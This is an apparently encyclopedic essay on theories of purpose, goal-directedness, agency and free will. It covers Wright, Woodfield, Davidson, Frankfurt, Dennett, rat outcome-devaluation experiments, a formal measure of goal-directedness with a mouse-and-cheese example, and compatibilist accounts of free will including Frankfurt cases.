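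Self-maintenance has more trouble explaining why Pacific salmon swim upriver to spawn and die, because the journey uses up the body that it is supposed to maintain. Wright's formula can explain the journey, because only salmon that made it left offspring. Capraru raises the same kind of problem with the parasite *Toxoplasma*, which can change a mouse's brain and behaviour in ways that help the parasite spread. The change doesn't help the mouse survive, or the mouse and parasite as a combined system. Self-maintenance seems to explain well why a cell takes in food, but not everything organisms do.

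Having a stake in staying alive may also not be enough for agency. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave in stable ways, though for very different reasons. In their theory, a system is autonomous if it regenerates the structures it depends on, and goal-directed if its activity favours its own survival. It becomes an agent only when it also anticipates, changing how it deals with its surroundings in light of what might happen. Barandiaran and Rama hold that an intentional agent must be able to change which goals it is committed to. An infant can therefore search for a toy purposefully without full intentional control of the search.

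### A creature with no past and a machine with needs

The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined an accident in a swamp that produces an exact molecular copy of him, known as Swampman. The copy has a beating heart but no ancestors. Capraru accepts that none of Swampman's parts has a function, because no history of useful effects explains why they exist. On the self-maintenance view, pumping blood is the heart's function from the first beat, because the rest of the body already depends on it.

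Suppose an alligator comes out of the water a minute later and Swampman runs. It is hard to deny that Swampman is trying to get away. It is easier to accept that its legs aren't *for* running, since running had nothing to do with how they came to exist. An accident this unlikely is weak evidence by itself, but it fits the plankton case. History seems to be a better guide to what a trait is for than to what an organism is trying to do.

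Swampman would soon acquire a history. If it presses a lever, gets food and presses again because the first press brought food, Wright's formula already applies to the second press.

A hypothetical machine makes and replaces all its own parts, including the parts that do the making, and breaks down for good if it stops. Its builders want it to guard a dark warehouse, but it runs on sunlight, and one day it leaves its post to recharge. It has failed by its builders' standards, but by the standard of self-maintenance it has done what it needed to do.

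Barandiaran and Rama agree with Nahas that an artifact typically gets its purpose from its designer or user. *Could Machines Develop Autonomous Agency?* contrasts physical objects and machines with organisms, whose goals, such as staying alive, originate internally. That contrast holds for thermostats, but it doesn't settle the case of this machine. Its builders gave it a need for sunlight, but animals didn't choose their needs either. If an organism has a stake in what happens to it because it maintains itself, then the machine has one too. Anyone who denies this needs a further condition, such as being alive or being able to feel. López-Díaz and Gershenson treat purpose that comes from within as one sign among several, not as a test that could separate every organism from every possible machine.

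## Purpose as the pursuit of a goal the agent has in mind

On a long-standing view, having a purpose in the full sense requires a mental representation of the goal. A diner who raises her hand has such a purpose, because she wants the waiter to come and thinks the gesture will bring him. A machine that leaves its warehouse to recharge in sunlight does not, because although it needs sunlight, it may have no representation of sunlight as something to get.

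This view explains several cases that are difficult for the other theories. An explorer's search for a city of gold can have a purpose even if the city doesn't exist, because the explorer wants to reach it and believes that it lies over the next ridge. The view also distinguishes an agent's purpose from the other effects of an action. When a woman opens a window, the room may cool, the traffic may get louder and papers may blow off the desk. If she only wanted a cooler room, cooling it was her only purpose.

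This account of purpose also covers people who give up easily, like the diner who won't wait an hour for her pork. Okasha suspects that theorists class human action as goal-directed because it comes from a representation of a goal, not because it closely resembles the regulation of body temperature.

### Wanting as the core case

The philosopher Andrew Woodfield defended this view in his 1976 book *Teleology*. In a review of the book, Quilici Gonzales, Teixeira and Oliveira (1983) use the example of Peter, who takes an antibiotic in order to cure his flu. On Woodfield's analysis, Peter takes it because he wants to cure his flu and believes that the antibiotic will help. The belief is false, since antibiotics do nothing against viruses. Wright's formula fails here as it does for the explorer, because taking an antibiotic has no tendency to cure flu.

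In Woodfield's full analysis, Peter's desire and belief must start and sustain a further desire, to take the antibiotic. Once he also believes that the moment is right, this desire must produce an inner state that controls the act of taking the antibiotic.

Woodfield also denied that a purpose has to benefit the agent. He imagined a calf with a genetic defect that makes it suck the tip of the cow's tail instead of her teats. The calf gets nothing from this, but it is surely trying to suck the tail. Someone who defines goals by survival could answer that the calf is after milk and is mistaken about where to find it. But that answer explains the calf's behavior by a want and a false belief, which is the kind of explanation Woodfield himself gives.

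Woodfield said that wanting is the core of our concept of a goal, but that we also have a broader concept, which covers any process that comes from an inner state sufficiently like wanting. The broader concept might apply to living things that want nothing, but he was doubtful about thermostats. According to Quilici Gonzales and colleagues, he thought we find it natural to say that a thermostat aims at a steady temperature partly because we project its builder's purpose onto it.

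Nagel thought the analogy with wanting failed for the tadpole, whose genetic material is not usefully like a desire or a belief. One difference is that Peter's desire and belief can vary separately. With the same desire to get well, he would have gone to bed if he had believed that rest would help, and if he learns that antibiotics don't work on flu, he can stop taking them and still want to get well. The tadpole doesn't seem to have one state that sets the goal and a separate, correctable state about how to reach it.

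Okasha agrees with Nagel about the tadpole. But the objection counts against the mental view only if the tadpole's development really is goal-directed, which Nagel took for granted. A defender of the view could reply that the development merely looks purposeful to us. Okasha takes this option seriously. A firefly's mating display and an immune system's production of T cells may have little in common except that both look to people as if someone were aiming at the result.

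Woodfield couldn't avoid the problem this way, because he held that statements about purpose can be objectively true and contrasted his position with the idea that we project purposes onto things. Nagel's objection therefore doesn't defeat his account of wanting, but it probably does defeat his extension of that account to development.

### Reasons and the question "Why?"

If purpose starts with wanting, we need to know how a want has to be related to an act. Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), approached this by defining intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. It applies to the diner's order, and would still apply if she had no particular reason for choosing pork. It doesn't apply if she was unaware of what she was doing or if the movement was involuntary. If her sleeve drags a fork off the table and a friend asks why she did that, she can reject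 the question by saying she didn't know she was doing it.

The difficulty is saying which sense of "Why?" the test uses. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" has answered a "Why?" question, but hasn't given a reason for acting. Anscombe saw a danger of circularity here, because the test is supposed to help explain phrases like "reason for acting".

The answers also depend on how we describe the act. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the example of Oedipus, who struck a man intentionally and, with the same blow, struck his father unintentionally. Asking "why?" repeatedly can show how the descriptions are ordered. A man is moving his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he is pumping water because he is refilling the supply to the house. If we keep asking, the answers eventually describe something that isn't happening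 yet, such as a hot bath this evening, and then they simply express his intention.

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, accepts that acts are intentional only under some descriptions, but adds that reasons are causes. In an essay first published in 1963, he says that a person's reason for acting consists of a "pro attitude" towards acts of a certain kind and a belief that the act is of that kind. Pro attitudes include desires, a sense of duty, and even a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint in someone who never thinks it worth doing.

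This breadth helps with the objection, made in *Woodfield's Analysis of Teleology*, that Woodfield implies all goals are desired. McShea and Babcock describe someone who clears the pine cones from his yard because he should, though there are other things he would rather do. He has a pro attitude towards clearing them, even if it is odd to say he desires it. But a broader notion of "wanting" explains less. Quilici Gonzales and colleagues complain that desire and belief may be as puzzling as purpose itself, and if wanting something just means having it as a goal, the theory is circular.

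Davidson's main argument that reasons are causes is that a person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose the diner is bored with her companions, and then her babysitter calls to say that her son is ill. She goes home. She had two reasons to leave, but perhaps she left only because of the call and would otherwise have stayed until midnight despite her boredom. Davidson thinks we can't make sense of this "because" unless one reason caused her to leave and the other didn't.

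Many philosophers at the time, including Anscombe, thought that reasons explain in a different way. On one version of their view, we understand why a driver raises his arm once we see that he is approaching a turn and that drivers signal by raising an arm. Davidson replied that all this could be true of a driver who raised his arm for some other reason. Fitting the act into a familiar pattern explains it only if the pattern includes the reason he acted on.

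### The climber

Even if reasons are causes, an intentional action can't be defined simply as behaviour that the agent's reasons cause. Davidson himself gave the best-known counterexample. A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This want and this belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens. They caused his hand to open, and they are the same want and belief that would explain his letting go on purpose, but he didn't let go intentionally.

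Davidson contrasts this with a case from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at someone and misses widely, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The man pulls the trigger intentionally, and his plan goes wrong only afterwards. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that, for an outcome to be intentional, events must roughly follow the course the agent had in mind. This seems to explain why the man didn't kill his victim intentionally, though Davidson wasn't sure that it did. It doesn't explain the climber's case, which went wrong earlier, between his reasons and the movement of his hand. Once his hold loosened, the weight went just as he had thought it would.

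Adding another mental step doesn't help. Suppose that wanting to be rid of the weight makes the climber want to loosen his hold, and this second want makes his hand open. The second want, like the first, could open his hand by unnerving him. Davidson still held that reasons are causes, but he despaired of spelling out how attitudes must cause an action for it to count as intentional.

The missing element seems to be control. Woodfield's last clause requires an inner state that controls the act, and no such state controls the climber's hand. If the rope had caught on his glove, he wouldn't have worked it free. If the other man had found a foothold and taken his own weight, the climber's hand might have opened anyway. A climber letting go on purpose would have responded to both events.

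Di Nucci (2013), in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, concludes that philosophers should stop trying to repair the causal theory and should define action by control. The climber case shows only that the right mental causes aren't enough without control. It doesn't justify abandoning the causal theory, because the control may itself have to come from the agent's mental states. Alfred Mele and Paul Moser, whom Di Nucci criticises, take this view when they require that the agent's plan suitably guide the act.

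### Agents without intentions

In 1978, Harry Frankfurt proposed a theory of action centred on control. As Di Nucci explains, Frankfurt thought a movement was an action if the agent was guiding it as it occurred, whatever its earlier causes. Guidance doesn't require constant correction. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never intervene, but he is still guiding the car if he is ready and able to intervene.

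Frankfurt distinguished purposive movements that the agent guides from those that some mechanism in the agent guides. Your pupils narrow in bright light, and narrow further if the light gets brighter, but you don't guide this movement. Coughing and sneezing are also usually passive, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, although in a minimal sense a person "does" them. Frankfurt also compared a spider walking along the ground with a spider whose legs move in the same pattern because a boy is pulling strings tied to them. Only the first spider is moving its legs. We can see this difference without supposing that the spider intends anything.

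It is harder to say what makes the guidance the spider's own. We know what the coasting driver would correct because we know roughly where he wants to go, but the account then depends on his wants again. If the spider wants nothing, something else has to determine what counts as going off course.

*Mind and Reality Lecture 12*, a set of lecture notes, questions whether spiders lack intentions. A Portia spider can seem to plan, because it appears to scan the terrain before it sets out, then takes a detour that puts its prey out of sight. According to Okasha, however, experiments show that it is following a simple rule about the horizontal lines in its field of vision. The spider still guides its own legs, so Frankfurt's contrast with the boy and the strings would hold.

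Tyler Burge set a lower threshold for agency in "Primitive Agency and Natural Norms", an article in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research. He held that an agent doesn't need to represent anything, but its behaviour must be coordinated across the whole organism and come from its central capacities, not just from a subsystem. A paramecium, which has only one cell, swims by beating the tiny hairs on its surface in a coordinated way, so its swimming counts as agency, while being carried along by a current doesn't. This idea is appealing, but it isn't obvious what counts as a central capacity in a single cell, or what experiment could show that Burge's threshold is wrong.

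| | Davidson | Frankfurt | Burge |
|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a movement an act | A belief and a pro attitude cause it in the right way | The agent guides it as it occurs | The whole organism produces and coordinates it |
| A spider walks | Not an act | Act | Act |
| A boy moves the spider's legs with strings | Not an act | Not an act | Not an act |
| A paramecium swims | Not an act | Unclear | Act |
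| A person's pupils narrow | Not an act | Not an act | Not an act |

Davidson's column depends partly on his view that only creatures with language have beliefs and desires. Okasha notes that this view isn't popular among scientists who study animal behaviour. Without it, Davidson's theory could count much of what animals do as action, if their behaviour comes from beliefs and desires.

### Testing whether a rat has a goal in mind

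A rat may press a lever because it wants food and has learned that pressing brings it. Or past rewards may have built a habit, so that the sight of the lever triggers the pressing and the rat needs no representation of the food. As long as the rat likes the food, its behaviour may look the same either way.

In 1981 the psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported a way to tell the difference. Hungry rats received two kinds of food, one for pressing a lever and the other for free. The experimenters then put some rats off the food they had worked for by following it with an injection of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. They put the other rats off the free food in the same way. Finally, they let all the rats press the lever, but no food came. The rats put off the food they had worked for pressed less than the others.

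The experimenters had to withhold the food in the final test. Otherwise, the rats could have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty. Because no rat had ever pressed the lever and got a food it already disliked, a rat could press less only by combining what it had learned about the lever with its new dislike of the food. If pressing had been only a habit, it would have continued as before, because a habit carries no information about the food. Illness alone can't explain the difference between the groups either, since both had been ill.

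Long training can remove the effect. In experiments that Adams published in 1982, rats that had made 100 rewarded presses pressed less once they no longer liked the food. Rats that had made 500 pressed about as much as rats that still liked it. People seem to have similar habits. For example, someone may flick the light switch when she enters a room during a power cut, even though she knows the power is off. But this change is hard to produce in people in the laboratory. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to show that longer training makes people's behaviour habitual.

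Okasha discusses two criteria that Dickinson later proposed for goal-directed action. The action must be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal, which the test with disliked food measures. It must also be sensitive to the causal link between the action and the outcome. If the experimenter makes the food depend on a different action, for instance, the animal must be able to learn this. Dickinson argued that rats meet both criteria. Okasha thinks the second is too strict, because an animal could act on simple beliefs and desires without being able to work out what depends on what.

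The test gives good evidence that something in the rat stands for the food and affects what the rat does. This counts against the view of the ethologist David McFarland. Okasha reports that McFarland thought even human goal-directedness is a delusion that natural selection has programmed into us, apparently because he didn't believe in mental representation at all. The test doesn't show that the rat is conscious of the food, or that its inner state is as rich as a human belief.

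An animal that fails the test may still have a purpose in some other sense. A rat that has made 500 rewarded presses may still steer its paw to the lever, and adjust if the lever is slightly out of place, so on Frankfurt's account it can still be acting. By Wright's formula it still presses for the sake of food. But its pressing no longer depends on how much it likes the food now. Even a rat whose pressing does depend on this needs only to want the food and connect it with the lever. It doesn't have to regard leaving the lever alone as an option.

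## Purpose as a way of interpreting behaviour

Adams and Dickinson made rats averse to their food to find out whether something inside a rat represents the food. The philosopher Dennett (1981) argued in *True Believers* that we can attribute beliefs and goals to a system without looking inside it. For him, a system has beliefs and goals if we can reliably predict its behaviour by assuming that it has them and acts on them rationally. The same test applies to people, spiders and chess computers. The difficulty is that we can describe almost anything as if it had a goal.

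### Three stances

Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, you use its physical make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she expects a pot left on the stove too long to burn. From the design stance, you ignore the materials and assume that the thing will work as designed. You can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, it may no longer work as designed, and you have to return to the physical stance to predict what it will do.

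From the intentional stance, you treat the thing as a rational agent. You work out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predict that it will pursue what it wants based on what it believes. This works well in chess, where a player usually has many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. If you assume your opponent wants to win, you can ignore most of the others.

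The thermostat is Dennett's simplest example. We can say that it turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. He accepts that this credits it with too much, since it has no concept of heat or a boiler. If engineers attached the same device to other equipment, it could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its "belief" is hardly about anything in particular. But suppose they give it an eye that detects shivering people and enough knowledge of geography to infer that Winnipeg is cold in December, and let it buy its own fuel. The more they add, the harder it becomes to use the device for anything except heating, and the more clearly its internal states are about the heat in this room. Dennett thinks real belief doesn't suddenly begin at any point in this process.

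If being able to predict a thing's behaviour from beliefs and desires shows that it has them, even a lectern seems to have them. We could say that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it will stay put. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern wouldn't move, and we picked the belief and the desire to fit. But the intentional stance, which treats a thing as having beliefs and desires, is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do.

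This reply also excludes the marble, because we can predict where it will stop from the shape of the bowl. But the reply seems to make whether something has a goal depend on how clever the observer is. An engineer who fully understands a thermostat can predict what it will do without the intentional stance, and a good enough physicist could do the same for people.

### What the Martians miss

Dennett answers with a thought experiment that grew out of an objection by the philosopher Robert Nozick. Some Martians are such good physicists that they can predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But many other movements, by him or by someone else, would have had the same effect on the market. If the Martians don't see this, they have missed something real. Similarly, the diner could order by saying "pork", pointing at the menu or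 nodding when the waiter suggests it. These movements have little in common physically, but each is a way of getting the pork. Dennett concludes that we can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but whether it works is an objective fact.

Dennett proposed a more general test ten years later, in *Real Patterns* (1991). He used a program to print six grids of 900 dots, each with a pattern of black bars, and added much more random noise to some grids than to others. Sending a grid dot by dot takes 900 bits. If the bars are fairly clear, a shorter message can describe them as ten black dots, ten white dots and so on, then list the exceptions. The noisiest grid has so many exceptions that this method doesn't shorten the message. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if nobody has thought of that description.

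Dennett calls his position on beliefs "mild realism". Richard Rorty, as Dennett describes him, thought that the pattern we see when we attribute beliefs exists only in the eye of the beholder. Jerry Fodor thought that it must be a pattern of structures in the brain, like sentences in a language of thought. Dennett thinks that such structures may well exist, but that the pattern in behaviour is real either way.

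*Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) draws on the practice of data scientists to question whether high-level models are compressed descriptions of fine-grained behaviour. Even if they are, compression doesn't show that a pattern involves a goal. The black bars can be described compactly, and the marble's path can be described by a short equation, but neither involves a goal.

*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* suggests a better way to tell when talk of goals is worthwhile. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to different sensory cues. Probably no single physiological explanation covers all of this behaviour and nothing else, but "it wants food" does. The marble and a simple thermostat both fail this test, because a single mechanism explains everything each of them does. A heating system that could also close the windows and wake someone to light a fire would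 come closer to passing.

### Biologists' talk of goals

When biologists attribute goals, are they stating facts, expressing a human bias or using a helpful device? Okasha thinks it depends on the case.

Some attributions of purpose are probably true. When a predator comes near, a piping plover pretends to have a broken wing and leads the predator away from its young, adjusting the display to the predator's position and movements. Ristau, who studied this behaviour, argued that the plover wants to lead the intruder away. Okasha takes no position on the plover, but he thinks that if mental representations cause much of what people do, we should expect the same of some other animals, because they share our ancestry and have similar nervous systems.

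Other attributions are mistakes. To say that a Portia spider plans its detours is to project a human way of thinking onto a simple rule. Okasha cites psychological studies suggesting that people are prone to see purpose where there is none, and he sees no reason to assume that scientists are immune. He accepts that Dennett may be right that no sharp line separates real beliefs and desires from apparent ones, but points out that there can still be clear cases of each.

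Evolutionary biologists also attribute goals that nobody takes literally. They often treat an organism as a rational agent whose overall goal is to survive and reproduce. For example, they might say that worker honeybees eat other workers' eggs because they want the queen's offspring to be reared instead. According to Okasha, the bee doesn't want anything and is responding to its hormones. "Want" here is shorthand for why natural selection favoured the behaviour.

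Okasha argues that talk of functions can't replace talk of goals, because functions belong to traits and goals belong to whole organisms. When we treat an organism as an agent, we presuppose that its traits work together towards one end, which he calls unity of purpose. This unity can fail, as when a parasite called the liver fluke makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass every evening and clamp itself to the tip, where a sheep is more likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside a sheep to complete its life cycle. Foraging helps the ant survive but climbing endangers it, so no single goal of the ant's explains both.

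Okasha also imagines a gene that makes a mother mouse kill any pups that lack a copy of it. The gene could spread, but we couldn't explain the killing as an attempt to leave surviving offspring. Most organisms have mechanisms that limit such conflicts between a gene and the organism carrying it, so it is usually safe to treat organisms as agents. Okasha, like Dennett, thinks this way of talking describes a real pattern, but he doesn't conclude that the bee literally has the goal.

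### Measuring how well a goal predicts

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure of how much better we predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain goal than by guessing at random. The paper represents the goal as a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. For a mouse in a maze, this might be +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

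With slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

MEG(π) = max over *m* of E[ Σ ( log *m*(D | S) − log(1/*n*) ) ]

- MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness, and π is how the system actually behaves.
- D is a decision, S is whatever the decision directly depends on, and *n* is the number of options.
- *m* is a prediction of how something pursuing the goal would behave, so *m*(D | S) is the probability it gives to the option that the system takes.
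- Σ adds up the decisions, and E averages over what the system actually does.

For each possible level of success, MacDermott and colleagues base their predictions on the most random behaviour that achieves it. This assumes as little as possible about the system, so the predictions don't depend on it being good at achieving its goals. For a single decision, the probability of each option is proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, all options are equally likely, and as β grows, the best option becomes almost certain.

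Suppose the maze has two sides and the cheese is equally likely to be on either. The mouse can smell where it is, and goes to that side 75% of the time. If we predict that it will always do so, the first mistake costs us an infinite penalty, because we gave that choice a probability of zero. The best prediction is 75%, which corresponds to a β of about 0.55. Using logarithms to base 2, so that the answer is in bits, we get:

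- average for the best prediction: 0.75 × log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 × log₂ 0.25 = −0.81
- average for a random guess: log₂ 0.5 = −1
- goal-directedness: −0.81 − (−1) = 0.19 bits

| How often the mouse goes to the cheese | Average for the best prediction | Goal-directedness (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 75% | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 50% | −1 | 0 |
| 25% | −0.81 | 0.19 |
| 0% | 0 | 1 |

(MacDermott and colleagues use natural logarithms, which make the top score 0.69. Their own example is a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time, which also happens to score 0.19 on that scale.)

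A score of 1 bit means each run doubles the odds that the mouse is after the cheese rather than moving at random. Ten perfect runs multiply the odds by 1,024, while ten runs at 75% typically multiply them by less than 4.

On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always finds it. They defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the result is to be an accident, though they note that a minus sign could mark avoidance. The mouse also doesn't have to think it could go either way, because the person building the model lists the options.

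MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure on a simulated agent that crosses a windy grid next to a cliff. The more random they made its moves, the closer its score came to zero. When they enlarged the goal from one square to four, the score of an agent that moved perfectly fell by about half, since more ways of moving would now succeed. They then searched for the utility function that best predicted the agent's moves, and the score stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the full four squares predicted its moves better.

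One problem is that the marble scores too high. Suppose someone puts it in a trough, to the left or right of the lowest point with equal probability. If we treat its direction as a decision and reaching the bottom as the goal, it scores 1 bit, the same as the perfect mouse. Dennett can exclude the marble because we can already use physics to predict where it will go, but the formula compares predictions based on the goal only with random guessing. An earlier method by Laurent Orseau and colleagues, which MacDermott and colleagues discuss, seems closer to Dennett in this respect because it estimates how likely a system is to be an agent and not "just a device".

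### The missing cheese and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively. In one of their examples, an agent moves through a maze that contains no cheese. No way of moving is better than any other for finding cheese, so looking for cheese is indistinguishable from wandering about. They say that a measure of goal-directedness would therefore count any agent as directed towards anything it can't influence.

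The formula doesn't have this result, because it gives zero when the system can't affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge the zero in a footnote, but reply that all behaviours are then equally goal-directed towards the cheese. Giving every behaviour a score of zero is a poor reason to call the measure too permissive. But the example does reveal a different problem, because a hungry mouse searching an empty maze surely has a goal, like the explorer looking for a city of gold, and it still scores zero. MacDermott and colleagues can answer that a lack of evidence for a goal doesn't show that there isn't one. We could look for that evidence by putting cheese in the maze the next day and seeing what the mouse does.

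In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether the mouse counts as goal-directed depends on how we model the situation. If all that matters is ending up in the hole, every route has the same utility and the mouse scores zero. If we also record which way the mouse went, it could score highly for a goal such as falling in from the left. MacDermott and colleagues accept that the choice of variables matters. If we count a system's own movements as the outcome, anything that behaves in a fixed way can get the top score.

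The hardest problem that Rajcic and Søgaard raise is how finely to state a goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tennis player might be trying to win, or to win by a certain margin. Experiments can settle some of these questions. If we swap the cheese for bread and the mouse is just as keen, it wasn't after cheese in particular. But we can always invent a more specific goal that fits everything the mouse has done so far. This seems to be a reason to think that some, but not all, questions about its goal have no answer. Dennett accepts something similar for people whose beliefs seem to contradict each other.

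Behaviour can also mislead because an agent may want something it can't reliably get. A mouse with no sense of smell might want the cheese very much and still go to it only half the time. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) makes this point about AI systems and combines tests of their behaviour with attempts to read their internal states.

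### Relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) extends this kind of worry from goals to agency as a whole. It uses four conditions, based largely on a 2009 proposal by Barandiaran and colleagues: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal and adapts what it does to pursue that goal. The paper argues that we can't apply any of these conditions without first making a choice, and calls the four choices together a reference frame.

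- **Boundary:** If a person is feeling her way with a stick, we can count the stick as part of her or as part of her surroundings.
- **Source of action:** Whether something causes its own actions depends on which variables we include in our causal model.
- **Goal:** We can say that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees wants it at 20 degrees, or that a rock wants to convince everyone it is a rock.
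- **Adaptation:** A system with a fixed rule may respond differently to different inputs. It is adaptive if any change in its response counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that this argument makes agency a property of the observer's perspective. They propose, as a minimum requirement, that the way an agent processes information must change with its own past activity. This requirement excludes the thermostat.

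That objection seems too quick. Speed is also relative to a frame, but a car's speed relative to the road isn't a matter of opinion. The weaker part of the argument is the claim that the choice of frame is arbitrary. Abel and colleagues point out that a utility function that assigns zero to every outcome is consistent with any behaviour. But it also predicts nothing, so MacDermott's formula gives it a score of zero for every system. We learn no more from the rock's supposed goal than we did from the lectern's. If we choose frames by how well they predict, which Abel and colleagues mention as a possibility, we can rule out many of the silly ones, though several good ones may remain, as with the stick.

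### Success as evidence

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, keeps Dennett's test but changes what passing it means. He thinks that Dennett's version leaves agency too much in the eye of the beholder. For List, success from the intentional stance is evidence that a system is an agent, and isn't what makes it one. Having a driving licence is evidence that you can drive, but your ability to drive doesn't consist in having the licence. Similarly, we believe in gravity because it explains how things move, and we take it to be a real force. (Agency is also one of List's three conditions for free will, along with alternative possibilities and control over one's actions.)

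List also denies that a full mechanical explanation would rule out agency. We can describe a person as a biophysical system, and for some medical purposes we should, but it can still be true that she voted for a party because she preferred it.

Frankfurt's boy with the strings shows how the two views differ. Suppose the boy moves the spider so skilfully, and with such fine strings, that we can predict its movements by assuming it wants to cross the table. On List's view, our success was good evidence that the spider was acting, but the strings show that the evidence was misleading. Dennett could say that we were predicting the boy and the spider together, and that our predictions will fail once the boy lets go. List's explanation is simpler and fits how we would normally describe the mistake.

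But List then has to say what agency is, apart from the evidence for it. He defines an agent as something that can pursue goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. Beliefs represent how things are, and desires represent a state to bring about. Whether a thermostat is an agent then depends partly on whether its setting really represents a temperature, and successful prediction alone can't settle that. Dennett would deny that there is a further fact. He thinks an internal state represents something only through its role in regulating the behaviour of a system that we can already predict from the intentional stance.

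## Free will as a capacity compatible with determinism

Suppose someone could repeatedly restart the universe from the same initial state, with the same laws. If determinism is true, a woman named Jill steals the same necklace at the same moment every time. Waller (2019), in *Free Will*, takes this story from a 2006 paper by Eddy Nahmias and colleagues. The story helps to explain why determinism doesn't worry compatibilists. Jill steals because she wants the necklace, and she might have left it alone if she had thought about how disappointed her family would be. We would judge her differently if she had a gun to her head or a severe compulsion to steal. Compatibilists point out that these differences exist even in a deterministic universe, and many of them think free will depends on such differences.

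List cites a 2023 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers in which almost 60% of the professional philosophers who responded described themselves as compatibilists. But compatibilists disagree about what free will is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some think determinism leaves us free to do otherwise, while others think free will doesn't require that freedom.

### If she had chosen to

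The conditional analysis is the traditional way to reconcile the freedom to do otherwise with determinism. Suppose a diner ordered the pork, but the kitchen also had veal and nothing would have stopped her from asking for it. On this analysis, she could have ordered the veal because she would have ordered it if she had chosen to. This conditional can be true even if the past and the laws of nature guaranteed that she would choose pork. Similarly, a glass on a shelf would have broken if someone had dropped it, even if it was certain that nobody would.

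Sekatskaya and Schurz (2021) trace the conditional analysis to David Hume and say it was popular among scientifically minded philosophers until John Austin and Keith Lehrer criticised it in the 1960s. In Lehrer's example, a man turns down a bowl of red sweets because they remind him of drops of blood, and his horror of blood is so strong that he can't choose to take one. On the conditional analysis, he could have taken a sweet, because he would have taken one if he had chosen to. But he couldn't have, because he couldn't make that choice.

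List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, adapts a logical argument of Lehrer's to the same end. Suppose that the man doesn't try to take a sweet, and that he can't take one unless he tries. Then he can't take one, but it may still be true that he would take one if he tried, so "he can" and "he would if he tried" must mean different things.

Some recent compatibilists appeal to general abilities instead. Christian List responds with the example of a pianist who can normally play a Beethoven sonata perfectly but freezes at an audition. She hasn't lost her general ability, but there is little she can do to play better that day.

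Schlosser, in *Traditional Compatibilism Reformulated and Defended*, tries to repair the older view by also giving a conditional account of the ability to choose otherwise. On a simple version, the diner could have chosen the veal if she would have chosen it on seeing a better reason to. The man with the sweets fails this test if he would refuse them whatever reasons he saw. This deals with Lehrer's case but leaves open whether the diner could have seen a better reason. In a deterministic world, she would have seen one only if the past or the laws had been different. Incompatibilists build on this in the consequence argument, which starts from the fact that nobody controls the laws or the distant past. A compatibilist can reply that a friend who says "you could have had the veal" isn't making a claim about the distant past. That is true of how we normally talk, but it doesn't settle what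 blame requires.

### The man who never had to step in

Other compatibilists argue that free will does not require the ability to do otherwise. In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacked the principle that a person is morally responsible for an act only if they could have avoided it.

Frankfurt first imagines that Jones decides for his own reasons to do something, and that someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones panics, forgets his decision and acts out of terror, he isn't responsible for the act. But if he takes the threat seriously, and it would have been enough to move him, yet he acts only on his original decision, he seems as responsible as he would have been without the threat. Someone could object that in the second case Jones could still have defied the threat and taken the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the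 story to remove that option.

In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to rob a shop. Black is very good at telling what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against the robbery, Black will make him do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to rob the shop for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided robbing the shop, but he seems just as much to blame as if Black had not been involved.

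Frankfurt concludes that a person isn't responsible if he acted *only* because he couldn't have done otherwise. Someone who also acted because he really wanted to can still be responsible. If Frankfurt had left out "only", an incompatibilist could say that in a deterministic world everyone acts because they can't do otherwise, so nobody is responsible.

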